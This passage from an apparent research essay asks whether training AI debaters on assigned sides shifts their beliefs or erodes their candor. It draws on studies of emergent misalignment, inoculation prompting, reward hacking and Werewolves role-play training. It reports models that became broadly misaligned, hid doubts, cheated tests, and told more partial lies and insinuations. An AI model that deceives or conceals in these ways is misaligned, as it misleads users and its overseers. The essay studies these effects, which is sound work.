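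A rival explanation is that training on these data makes the model play a liar. In the persona selection model, each training reply changes the odds that the assistant is one kind of character or another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a liar would write "Remain won" half the time. If the model represents Leave as the winner, an honest character would write it 1 percent of the time, so the reply multiplies the odds of a liar by 50. If the model has come to represent Remain as the winner, an honest character would write it 80 percent of the time, so the reply is evidence of honesty. The liar explanation therefore also predicts more misalignment where the true belief survives, even if the conflict itself has no effect.

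Independent evidence suggests that characters affect misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI broke GPT-4o's activations into many features and found one that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Some reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that misalignment training strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm in four open models and weakened features for the assistant's identity. Strengthening single features raised misalignment to as much as 62 percent in models that had been well behaved.

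Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' measurements also fit this account. As the errors in the training data got worse, the models' activations on neutral questions moved toward dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulative cunning. But a screen of the training data for eight such traits found similar overall levels in instructed and immersive answers, although the instructed ones did more harm. This is only weak evidence against the liar account, because the screen covered traits chosen in advance and used a model that had not yet been trained on the data.

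Wang and colleagues found that models trained on subtly wrong advice became slightly more misaligned than models trained on cartoonishly wrong advice, such as never seeing a doctor. This fits poorly with a simple rule that more disbelief means more misalignment. Someone trying to deceive would choose subtle errors, whereas obvious ones might be a joke. But the difference may come from the scoring, because models trained on the obvious errors also gave more absurd answers in the test, which the grading rules treated as incoherent instead of misaligned.

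To test between the accounts, researchers could take a model that asserts a fact it disbelieves and train it further on documents that make it believe the fact. If the conflict between assertion and belief sustains the misalignment, the misalignment should fall. If the model has learned to play a liar, believing one fact should make little difference. The experiment would need a comparison model trained on unrelated documents, because Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code.

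*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that using synthetic documents to implant a belief about reward hacking did not protect a model against emergent misalignment when it later trained on reward hacking. The researchers measured the belief with tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, and also asked the model to judge the kind of hacking it would train on. The result suggests that a model's opinion of its conduct may matter less than the conduct itself. But if the implanted belief was shallow, as the title implies, a deeper one might still have helped.

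### How far this is from debate training

The results for the 12 facts all come from Qwen3.6-27B, and the broader experiments cover only the Qwen and Gemma families. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used only supervised training, with small adapters called LoRA, and did not test DPO. Their findings therefore apply more to the stage in which a debater copies speeches than to the stage that compares two speeches for the same side.

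A debater trained on both sides of every question defends the true answer half the time. This could reduce misalignment, which Wang and colleagues found depended on the share of incorrect examples. About 40 percent of the examples in Arnesen and colleagues' supervised data were ordinary instructions, which also lowers that share. But dilution may only hide the problem. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which models trained on diluted data passed general tests but still misbehaved on prompts resembling their training data. Tests of a debater should therefore include plain questions written in the style of a debate prompt.

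The biggest difference is in the training prompts. *Knowingly Wrong* removed the instruction to answer falsely from its training prompts, so the model learned to answer plain questions falsely, and the false assertions did not have to carry over from a debate prompt. A debater's training prompt still includes the instruction to defend a side. The model can argue for "money" by following that instruction, so it has less reason to learn to answer falsely when nobody has told it to.

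## Keeping the instruction to argue a side in the training prompt

The best reason to expect little carry-over from debate training is that the debater's prompt includes an instruction to defend a particular side. This could limit carry-over in two ways. First, the instruction leaves training less to change. If it raises the probability of "money" from 0.2 to 0.95, training on that word pushes its score up with a strength of 0.05 instead of 0.8. Second, the instruction makes the training prompt less like the plain question. This may lower K, the similarity of the two prompts in the model's gradients, so that each update changes the answer to the plain question less.

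### An outside reason for the speech

Students paid $20 to praise a dull task had an outside reason for what they said, and they ended up liking the task less than students paid $1. An instruction to argue a side seems to give a debater the same kind of reason. The debater wrote "money" because somebody told it to, so its speech is poor evidence of what it thinks.

But a student who took $20 still remembers the money when the interviewer asks for his opinion, so he can discount what he said. A debater that gets a plain question in a new conversation has neither the instruction in its prompt nor a memory of it. The instruction can protect the model only during training, by changing what each update does to the weights.

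The $20 also explains everything the student said to promote the task, including exaggerations he made up on the spot. An instruction explains only what it already leads the model to write. "Defend 'money'" makes the assertion about money likely, but it may not make the model likely to hide a weak point. If the training speeches hide weak points, the model can still learn that habit from them.

The human evidence that being told to argue a side protects against belief change has also weakened. In the 39-laboratory replication, students who were ordered to write the essay changed their views as much as those who had agreed to write it.

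### Adding the unwanted behavior to the prompt

In October 2025, two groups tested a similar idea called inoculation prompting. They told the model in the training prompt to produce the unwanted behavior, then left out that instruction when they used the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60 percent of the time and in French about 40 percent. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish examples and nothing before the French ones, the trained model reliably answered in French. When they put a similar instruction before only the French examples, it answered in Spanish.

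In another experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included an instruction to answer in Spanish, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction mainly suppressed the trait it named. In debate training, the assigned answer corresponds to the Spanish, and a habit such as leaving out doubts corresponds to the capitals. An instruction that names only the answer may therefore not keep the model from learning the habit.

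Tan and colleagues think inoculation works because the instruction already makes the model more likely to show the trait, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. To test this, they trained a Qwen model to write in capitals as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after this training. The protection therefore depends on how much the instruction raises the likelihood of the trait.

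The French examples had no instruction, so they also taught the model what to do without one. In debate data, every speech comes with an instruction to defend a side. The ordinary instructions that Arnesen and colleagues mixed into their supervised stage may have had the same role as the French examples.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen-2-7B on 24,000 replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. They selected replies that were both persuasive and toxic, with an average harassment score of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the five training instructions they tried, all of which asked for a hostile reply, four produced a less hostile model than ordinary training followed by a request for respectful replies at test time. An AI judge also rated these four models slightly more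 persuasive, although it may simply have scored politer replies higher.

The fifth instruction described the same kind of reply, asking for one that would "trigger a moderation API", but it did not work. Instructions that drew more harassment from the model before training generally protected it better afterwards (correlation 0.69).

Small differences in wording mattered in another of their experiments, which trained a Gemma model with 2 billion weights on conversations where the user's solution was always right. The training instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the model less likely to agree with wrong solutions later. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit, and telling the model to say that the user was correct also worked poorly. A debate prompt tells a model what to argue, so it is closer to the less effective wordings. But this result comes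 from one small model and one kind of task.

### How much of the change reaches plain questions

Wichers and colleagues describe inoculation with a simple model. Let T(M, C) be how strongly model M shows a trait in context C. M₀ is the model before training and M₁ the model after training with the instruction. C₀ is a plain prompt and Cₛ the same prompt with the instruction. Then:

k = [T(M₁, C₀) − T(M₀, C₀)] / [T(M₁, Cₛ) − T(M₀, Cₛ)]

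If k is 1, training changes the trait as much without the instruction as with it. If k is 0, the change appears only when the instruction is present. This k is a ratio of changes in behavior, whereas K compares gradients, but a low K would tend to produce a low k. If training brings the trait to the level T* found in the training data, the trait in plain answers becomes:

T(M₁, C₀) = T(M₀, C₀) + k [T* − T(M₀, Cₛ)]

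The term in brackets is what the model still has to learn once the instruction has had its effect. The table gives invented figures for a debater defending a wrong answer. It shows how often the debater asserts that answer and how often it leaves out a doubt it should mention.

| | Asserts the assigned answer | Leaves out a doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question, before training | 10% | 10% |
| With the instruction, before training | 90% | 40% |
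| In the training speeches (T*) | 95% | 90% |
| Plain question, after training, k = 0.1 | 10.5% | 15% |
| Plain question, after training, k = 1 | 15% | 60% |

Training hardly raises the rate of the assigned answer in plain answers, even when k is 1, because the instruction already led the debater to assert it and only 5 points remained to learn. The habit of omitting doubts spreads to plain answers unless k is low. The model predicts that, without any instruction in the training prompt, both traits would reach their training levels in plain answers, 95 percent for the assigned answer and 90 percent for omitted doubts.

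Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on responses written in particular styles, such as playful and brief, and measured eight traits, including confidence and skepticism. In 32 comparisons, k was consistently close to 1 and a little lower for large changes. This counts against the idea that training ties new habits to the instruction. If debaters behaved the same way, the instruction would protect only against what it already made the model do.

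Their coding experiment suggests that k can also be much lower. They trained the base version of Qwen-2-7B, which had not learned to follow instructions, on programs that cheated by passing only the test shown in the prompt. None of the four instructions to cheat made the original model cheat, so the bracket was as large as it was without them. Yet adding them to the training prompts reduced cheating after training, and with two of them, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid C#, worked much worse. To fit these results, k would have to be low for the instructions to cheat and higher for the unrelated ones, so a developer can't assume one value for every instruction and trait.

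Early results in the coding and Reddit experiments also suggested that inoculation may work less well when training lasts longer. Wichers and colleagues suspect that training eventually overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction.

### Misalignment that general tests miss

A low k keeps a habit out of plain answers without removing it from the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that behave well on general tests but badly on prompts that resemble their training. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if they used fish or seafood, as 20 percent did. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the trip was for fishing.

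The researchers found the same pattern when the training prompt gave an acceptable reason for the behavior. In an older dataset, users ask for insecure code for legitimate purposes, such as teaching a class. GPT-4.1 trained on this dataset gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers presented the same questions as class material, an average of 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. GPT-4o reached only 0.3 percent after the same training on insecure code, so the effect varies between models.

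An experiment called Obvious Lies is closer to defending a wrong answer. The training prompt told the model to give obviously incorrect answers to trivia questions and to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 of the incorrect answers. Under the same prompt, it also gave misaligned answers to open questions unrelated to trivia. The rate was 21.6 percent when another model had written the training answers and 11.6 percent when GPT-4.1 had written them itself.

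On this evidence, debate training is riskier in the supervised stage, where the model copies speeches it didn't write, than in the DPO stage. However, training a model on its own answers instead of others' wasn't reliably better, since it helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

Training on reasoning also reduced misalignment. After DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on another model's wrong answers without any reasoning, 18.4 percent of its answers were misaligned under the training prompt. When the other model reasoned before answering, the rate was 3.1 percent if the training data included the reasoning and 6.3 percent if the researchers had removed it. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning works like a longer instruction, because it explains that the user wants a wrong answer. A debater trained to reason before each speech might similarly restate that its side was assigned.

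Their experiments used only supervised training. They cite work at Anthropic in which inoculation reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 percent when a model learned to exploit its reward in reinforcement learning. That work tested the model without the training instruction, so the tests may have missed misalignment that the instruction would bring back.

### Which requests resemble a debate

If debate training leaves habits that depend on context, how much they matter depends on how often ordinary requests trigger them. The wording of a request is an unreliable guide to whether it will trigger them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model also gave misaligned answers when told that it was a maximally truth-seeking AI, although the original model did not when told the same thing.

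Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a model's activations could better predict which prompts bring back the trained behavior. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical, financial and other advice with the same instruction about malice. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time without a system prompt and 48.1 percent of the time with the training instruction. The researchers then tried many other prompts and, for each, compared the activations just before the model began its answer with the average for the training examples.

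| Correlation with how strongly a prompt revived the trait | Similarity of activations | Similarity of wording and meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, 7B model | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers, 14B model | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals, 7B model | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals, 14B model | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Kwon and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations changes the behavior, so these correlations don't show that the similarity causes the behavior. But the method could help find everyday requests that put a debater in nearly the same state as a debate prompt does.

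The most likely candidates are requests for one-sided writing, such as an opinion piece for a four-day week. The user wants a one-sided answer here, although a made-up quotation would still be harmful. The risk is greater when a request resembles a debate but the user wants a judgment. For example, someone might ask for the case for rent control to decide how to vote, or paste in a long contract and ask which of two readings is right. A user might also mention that a colleague disagrees, which gives the model something like an opponent. In each case, a model that had learned to leave out doubts could mislead the user even if it had no false beliefs about rent control or the contract.

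A prompt that tells the model the debate is over and asks for its honest opinion may also resemble the training prompt, because it mentions a debate. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, models had trained with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character, and the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", revived a suppressed Hitler persona. When the training instruction was worded differently, only prompts very close to it revived the persona.

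### Claims marked as false or as somebody else's

These experiments measured behavior. The evidence is mixed on whether a label in the training text also keeps a model from believing a false claim.

When Slocum and colleagues labeled their synthetic documents as false, the models' belief fell only for the most implausible facts. They also varied the apparent source by making the people and institutions in the documents well known, invented or absent, and the models adopted the false facts about equally in all three versions.

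Their usual training also put a meaningless tag before each synthetic document and mixed in ordinary web pages. These two steps reduced how often the models brought up the false fact in answers to unrelated questions, but the models still used it in answers to relevant questions, even though those questions had no tag. Similarly, in Sutradhar and Roger's experiment, higher learning rates led the model to believe tagged facts even when the tag was absent.

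Role-play gives a more reassuring result. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical characters, using 300 answers for each. One was Charles Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. They then used a truthfulness probe to score false claims that each character would have believed, on a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

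After this training, the model answered as the character 98 percent of the time when asked who it was, but the probe's score for the false claims rose by only 0.05. In a model with emergent misalignment, the score for false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The researchers also wrote a false claim into each model's side of a conversation and told the model that many experts disagreed. The role-playing model defended the claim 14 percent of the time and the misaligned model 56 percent. The role-playing model's prompt still described its character during these tests, which gave it more reason to defend the claims than a plain conversation would have.

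A more thorough kind of character training, which used DPO and then trained the model on its own descriptions of itself in the role, raised the probe's score by 0.12 and the rate of defense to 62 percent. Its DPO stage rewarded answers in character over answers out of character. DPO for debaters compares two speeches for the same side, so it is less likely to strengthen the model's commitment to that side.

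The role-play result may not conflict with the one about documents labeled as false, because the two studies used very different amounts of training. Slocum and colleagues normally used 40,000 documents about one fact, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues used 300 answers to convey a whole character. Playing a role may have kept the model's beliefs from changing, or there may have been too little training to change them.

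Attributing the training text to someone else also protects a model's answers less than these probe scores might suggest. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, replies labeled as Sam's thoughts still had at least three quarters of the effect of the model's own. That experiment measured which replies the model preferred, so a model's answers could change even if the label kept its beliefs from changing.

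### What the "assigned side" label can contain

None of these experiments trained debaters, but they suggest that keeping the instruction to argue a side in the training prompt limits some effects of training better than others. It should mostly keep the model from giving the assigned answer outside debates. A capable model already asserts that answer when the prompt tells it to, so it has little left to learn. Debate training also repeats each answer far less often than the methods that implant false beliefs.

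The instruction should be much less effective against habits of argument, especially in the DPO stage. Both speeches in a pair follow the same instruction, so it can't explain why one wins. If one speech wins because it leaves out a doubt, the instruction "defend 'money'" does little to predict that omission, so the model learns it as a new habit.

A developer could try to inoculate the debater against hiding its doubts by naming that behavior in the training prompt, for example by saying that it is allowed. If this worked, the model would report its doubts when asked a plain question, but it might still hide them when asked to make the case for rent control.

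## Which human findings predict something testable about debate training

An experiment on AI debaters could directly test whether telling a model to argue a side protects its plain answers better than it prevents bad habits of argument. Studies of people suggest other things to test. A human finding is useful here if a developer can vary something that corresponds to it, such as the sides a model argues or the wording of its prompt, and if some result would contradict it.

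| Finding in people | How well it stands | Prediction for debate training | Result against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing one side shifts belief toward it | Well, but the shift is small | A model that always argues one side of a question moves toward it in plain answers | It moves no more than a model trained on neutral text |
| Free choice enlarges the shift | Badly; a replication with 4,898 students found no such effect | Prompts that nominally offer a choice of side cause more carry-over than prompts that assign one | Both cause the same carry-over |
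| Outside justification shrinks the shift | Uncertain; the classic result comes from groups of 20 | Giving a reason for the assignment in the prompt reduces carry-over | The reason makes no difference |
| Preparing one side's arguments is enough | Well for the shift, less well for its cause | Training on private notes for one side works about as well as training on speeches | Only the speeches cause a shift |
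| Hearing the opponent does not undo the shift | Fairly well, though it may reduce it | One-sided debate and one-sided consultancy cause similar shifts | Debate causes a clearly smaller shift |
| Experience reduces the shift for facts but not for confidence | Moderately; nobody assigned experience at random | Late in training, new questions shift factual answers less, but the model still overrates its side's chances | Both effects shrink, or neither does |
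| Accuracy incentives do not remove the shift | Moderately; the incentives were weak | The shift remains when the test prompt says that accuracy will be scored | The shift disappears |
| The shift depends on treating the audience's view as shared | Tentatively; the experiments were small and mostly measured memory | With equal rewards, a judge described as trustworthy causes more carry-over | The description makes no difference |

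Even if a prediction succeeds, models and people may change for different reasons. For instance, giving the model a reason for the assignment could reduce carry-over because it makes the speech more probable before training, as in inoculation prompting. The result would resemble the effect of the $20 payment but would not involve dissonance.

The prediction about accuracy also helps separate belief from candor. If a shift disappears when the prompt mentions scoring, the model probably still had its old belief and had only stopped reporting it. In people, the shift came with a loss of accuracy. Adjudicators who answered the same questions at the online tournaments had a 69.3 percent chance of winning the accuracy prize, according to Schwardmann and colleagues, compared with 65.6 percent for debaters offered €5 and 65.3 percent for those offered €50, though adjudicators may also have known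 more to begin with. The promise of scoring should appear only in the test, because training the model on a reward for accuracy would update its weights again and could correct the belief that the experiment is meant to measure.

The last prediction in the table has the weakest basis, since the training loss has no term for trust. But *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found that models allowed to pick a side tended to choose the side that suited the judge's described persona rather than the side they had favored beforehand. A test of what a debater believes should therefore not mention a judge.

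### Findings without a clear prediction

If dissonance works through bodily arousal, a person who blames her racing heart on coffee should change her mind less than one who blames it on what she just said. Training has nothing like the racing heart or the coffee. A researcher could tell a model that it feels tense, but this would test only how the model responds to a description of tension.

*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) simulated the classic experiments with actors based on language models. It gave them separate decision rules for dissonance, self-perception and self-consistency, a related theory in which people protect their view of themselves. A minimal actor used for comparison didn't change its attitude in any condition. The simulation can show what happens when an actor follows one of these rules, but a gradient step doesn't add such a rule to a debater,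 so the simulation doesn't predict the effects of training.

The studies of amnesia don't give a clear prediction either, because they disagree about whether people have to remember a choice for it to change their preferences. It is also hard to derive a prediction from the finding that part of the debaters' shift lasted overnight, because a model's weights stay the same until somebody trains it again. Further training on unrelated text may be the nearest counterpart to a night's sleep, but a developer can't learn from the tournaments how much training would correspond to one night.

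### Experiments that have run part of the test

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained models on games that assign each player a hidden role. In Werewolves, two players secretly work together and have to keep the other four from voting them out. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters first learned to imitate turns from 292 games that stronger models had won, then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for winning. The training program played each deal of roles eight times and compared the results, so it compared attempts from the same position, as in debate training with assigned sides.

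The researchers also tested the model outside the games, on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to conceal bad news. The untrained model told outright falsehoods in 62 percent of conversations. This fell to 47 percent after the copying stage and to 31 percent after 240 steps of reinforcement learning. Over those steps, however, partial lies, such as concealing or evading, rose from 27 to 45 percent. The share of truthful replies did not change significantly, so counting only false statements would have made the model look more honest than it was.

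Similarly, hidden players in the games made fewer statements they knew were false but more often accused players they knew were innocent. The share of speeches with such accusations rose from 22 percent after copying to 40 percent after 240 steps. He and colleagues point out that other players could use the record of the game to refute false claims but not these accusations. An opponent in a debate may likewise discourage false quotations without discouraging insinuations.

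This experiment tests whether playing assigned roles affects a model's candor outside the game, but it can't test whether it changes the model's beliefs. A player who is secretly a werewolf knows it throughout, so there is no disputed claim she could be persuaded of. The model also learned to play the other side, coordinate votes and keep secrets, any of which might have affected how it answered users.

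Two other experiments trained models to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmless persuasive text and then measured how often it tried to persuade without being asked. The rate rose from 23 to 59 percent on conspiracy theories and from 59 to 72 percent on ordinary matters of opinion, but barely changed on controversial claims, where it was already 78 percent. The trained model also often took a definite stance for or against a claim. Advocacy can therefore carry over to requests that don't call for it. The model might have come to believe what it was saying or become readier to take any side, and both would count as attempts to persuade.

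*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) used DPO on 3,000 examples to teach three open models to choose effective persuasive strategies. Their accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, changed by less than half a point, which makes widespread loss of knowledge unlikely. However, the models' beliefs about the particular claims they argued for could still have changed, because a change on a few disputed questions might not affect the score on a general exam.

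### Sixteen ways to train a debater

A fuller experiment could vary four features of training independently, which gives 16 combinations.

| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Sides argued on each question | One, drawn by lot | Both, equally often |
| Format | Debate | Consultancy |
| Training signal | Copying speeches | Reward from a judge |
| Assigned side during the weight update | Kept in the prompt | Removed from the prompt |

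The questions should test the model's recall, with no story or table supplying the answers. For example, one could ask whether a port declined because its harbor silted up or because the railway bypassed it. The experimenters should choose questions that the model answers consistently before training but without near certainty, so that its belief can move in either direction.

Every combination should use the same number of speeches per question. The models trained by imitation can copy winning speeches written by the models trained on rewards, so that both groups learn from similar text and a difference between them is more likely to come from the loss.

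The model needs the assignment to know which speech to write, but the training program can delete the assignment afterwards, when computing the weight update. In reward-based training, each comparison must still be between two speeches for the same side, so that the judge's preference between the answers doesn't affect the reward.

If the assignment stays in the prompt, the experimenters should check that the model still follows it. Kenton and colleagues told their players to behave badly. For example, they told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion. Reinforcement learning mostly overrode these instructions, and accuracy rose to about the same peak as with ordinary prompts. But with a weak judge, the misleading critic kept inventing arithmetic errors because the judge believed them. A reward for defending the assigned side supports the instruction, so debaters will probably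 keep following it. Swapping the sides in the prompt would test this.

If the argument about comparing speeches for the same side is right, beliefs should shift most in models trained to copy speeches for one side with the assignment removed. They should hardly shift in models trained on rewards for both sides with the assignment kept. Either group could develop a habit of leaving out doubts. If reward-trained models moved toward a single assigned side as far as the copying models did, the argument would be missing something important.

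The experiment also needs two controls. In the first, the model trains on neutral replies of similar length and style, which shows how much fine-tuning alone changes its answers. Adjudicators served as a similar reference point at the online tournaments. Their factual beliefs averaged 54.6, compared with 60.5 for debaters supporting the motions and 51.5 for those opposing them, so researchers could see that both sides had moved.

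In the second control, the model reads the debaters' speeches without producing them. The speeches appear in the user's messages, the assistant's replies only acknowledge them, and training updates the weights on the speech text. Reading alone could cause a shift, as it often did when Cisneros-Velarde put one-sided arguments in prompts. If reading and arguing produced equal shifts, the debaters' shift would not depend on producing the speeches. The control is imperfect because training a model on a text teaches it to predict that text wherever it appears in the conversation, whereas a person can read a speech without learning to recite it.

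If no combination shifts belief, the measures may not be sensitive enough, or the model may have argued each question too few times. The experimenters could check the measures on a model trained on thousands of documents that assume a false answer, since that training should change its belief. They could also train some debaters on a hundred speeches per question instead of a dozen.

### Telling belief from candor

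After training, the experimenters would start new conversations that don't mention a debate and ask each model the questions it had argued, new questions on the same subjects, and questions on unrelated subjects. A change of belief about the port should appear mainly in answers to the questions the model had argued, and perhaps to closely related ones, whereas a general habit of hiding doubts should appear in answers to all three kinds.

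Belief should be measured in more than one way, such as with multiple-choice probabilities and a truthfulness probe. But training can change the direction in the activations that the probe relies on. Sturgeon and colleagues found that after fine-tuning made Llama 3.3 70B broadly misaligned, the new direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the original, where 1 would mean no change. They therefore fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model and rescaled its output from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

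They also compared false claims that a historical character would have believed with false claims on the same topics that he would have rejected. A debate experiment can make a similar comparison. Suppose the railway is the true cause and the debater argued for the silted harbor. The probe should also score a third explanation that nobody defended, such as a fire. If both the harbor and fire scores rise, training may have blurred the difference between true and false claims about the port. If only the harbor score rises, the model has probably moved toward the claim it argued.

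The third measure is whether the model relies on the claim in another task. The experimenters might ask it to plan a museum exhibition about the port and see which cause it builds the exhibition around. In Sturgeon and colleagues' study, role-playing models reasoned from their characters' false beliefs about 35 percent of the time, and misaligned models reasoned from their own false claims 82 percent.

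Debaters practise holding their ground, so a test that challenges their claims should also challenge true statements for comparison. A debater that defended everything equally would give no sign of believing its assigned side in particular. In 65 percent of cases, the role-playing models defended true statements that their characters would have accepted. They defended false ones far less often, so they were not simply resisting every challenge.

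To measure candor, the experimenters could ask the model before training for the strongest points against each answer and record which ones it accepts. After training, they would ask the plain question, how sure the model is, and why, and count how many of those points it mentions. They would then ask directly about each point it omitted. If the model still agrees that the point counts against its answer, it has left out a doubt that it still represents. If it now rejects the point, its belief about the evidence may have changed.

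Standard questions about misalignment can't replace this test. Wu and colleagues found that their models gave misaligned answers at most 0.1 percent of the time, even though training had changed how readily they said "I don't know".

With invented figures for questions on which the model argued one side, the four combinations of belief and candor could look like this:

| Belief | Candor | Plain answers for the assigned side | Other tasks that rely on that side | Change in probe score | Accepted doubts mentioned |
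|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Intact | 50% | 50% | 0 | 80% |
| Moved | Intact | 60% | 60% | +0.10 | 80% |
| Unchanged | Lost | 60% | 50% | 0 | 55% |
| Moved | Lost | 60% | 55% | +0.05 | 55% |

The last three rows differ only in the other columns. A model trained on both sides may also lose candor while its plain answers stay at 50 percent, in which case only the last column would change. Real results will probably be less tidy. For example, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' multiple-choice probabilities disagreed with their probe, and the same could happen with debaters. Experimenters should decide in advance how to interpret such disagreements.

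### How many questions and how many training runs

If the experimenters assign sides at random, the model's answers will match its assigned side about half the time before training, however much it knows, which gives the experiment a convenient baseline. For models that argue both sides, the experimenters can pick one side at random as a dummy assignment, and the match should stay near 50 percent.

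Suppose they want to detect a rise from 50 to 55 percent. They accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If each group answers its own independent questions, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.55. The constants z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 come from the chosen risk and power. The result is 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 questions per group.

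Asking the same questions before and after training reduces this number, because most answers probably stay the same and cancel out. If a share d of the answers changes, the formula becomes:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² [d − (p₂ − p₁)²] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If 10 percent of the answers move toward the assigned side and 5 percent move away, d is 0.15 and about 460 questions are enough. Arnesen and colleagues used 1,252 questions for DPO, which is well over 460 but short of the earlier figure. The neutrally trained model should answer the same questions, since any fine-tuning might change some answers. Several questions about one port or one story provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions, because a model that changes its answer to one may change its answers to the others.

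Asking more questions can't make up for having only one training run. Each run depends on a seed, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the examples. With one run, the experimenters can measure precisely how that model answers, but they can't tell whether the same method would produce a similar model with a different seed.

In He and colleagues' experiments, two runs of the same method won almost the same share of the games they had trained on, 81.1 and 81.4 percent after 180 steps. On new games, the first run won 54.4 percent and the second 38.1 percent. The researchers had chosen the first run's checkpoint because it did best on new games, so this gap probably exaggerates the usual variation. Still, carry-over to new games varied far more than the trained skill did, and carry-over is what a debate experiment would measure. Wu and colleagues' results, by contrast,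 were similar across three seeds in each of four models, so we can't assume which pattern debaters will follow.

If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of τ, and each group has R runs, this variation alone gives the difference between two groups a standard error of:

SE = τ √(2/R)

Suppose τ is 3 percentage points. With one run per group, the standard error is 4.2 points, so a real shift of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance even with a million questions. With ten runs per group, the standard error falls to 1.3 points.

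Running each of the 16 combinations ten times would take 160 runs, but fewer would do because a comparison can pool runs across combinations. Three seeds per combination would take 48 runs, with 24 arguing one side and 24 arguing both. The standard error of the difference between these two groups would be about 0.9 points. The comparison could still miss an effect that occurs in only a few combinations. If only the copying models with the assignment removed shifted, and they shifted by 8 points, the average shift across all the one-sided models would be just 2 points. The experimenters should therefore run extra seeds for the combinations in which they expect the largest shift.

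Experimenters should also decide beforehand when to stop training. Between steps 180 and 240, the main run in He et al. improved from 81.1 to 85.6 percent on its training games but fell from 54.4 to 44.7 percent on new ones. An experimenter who chose the checkpoint after seeing the results could report either a large or a small carry-over from the same run.
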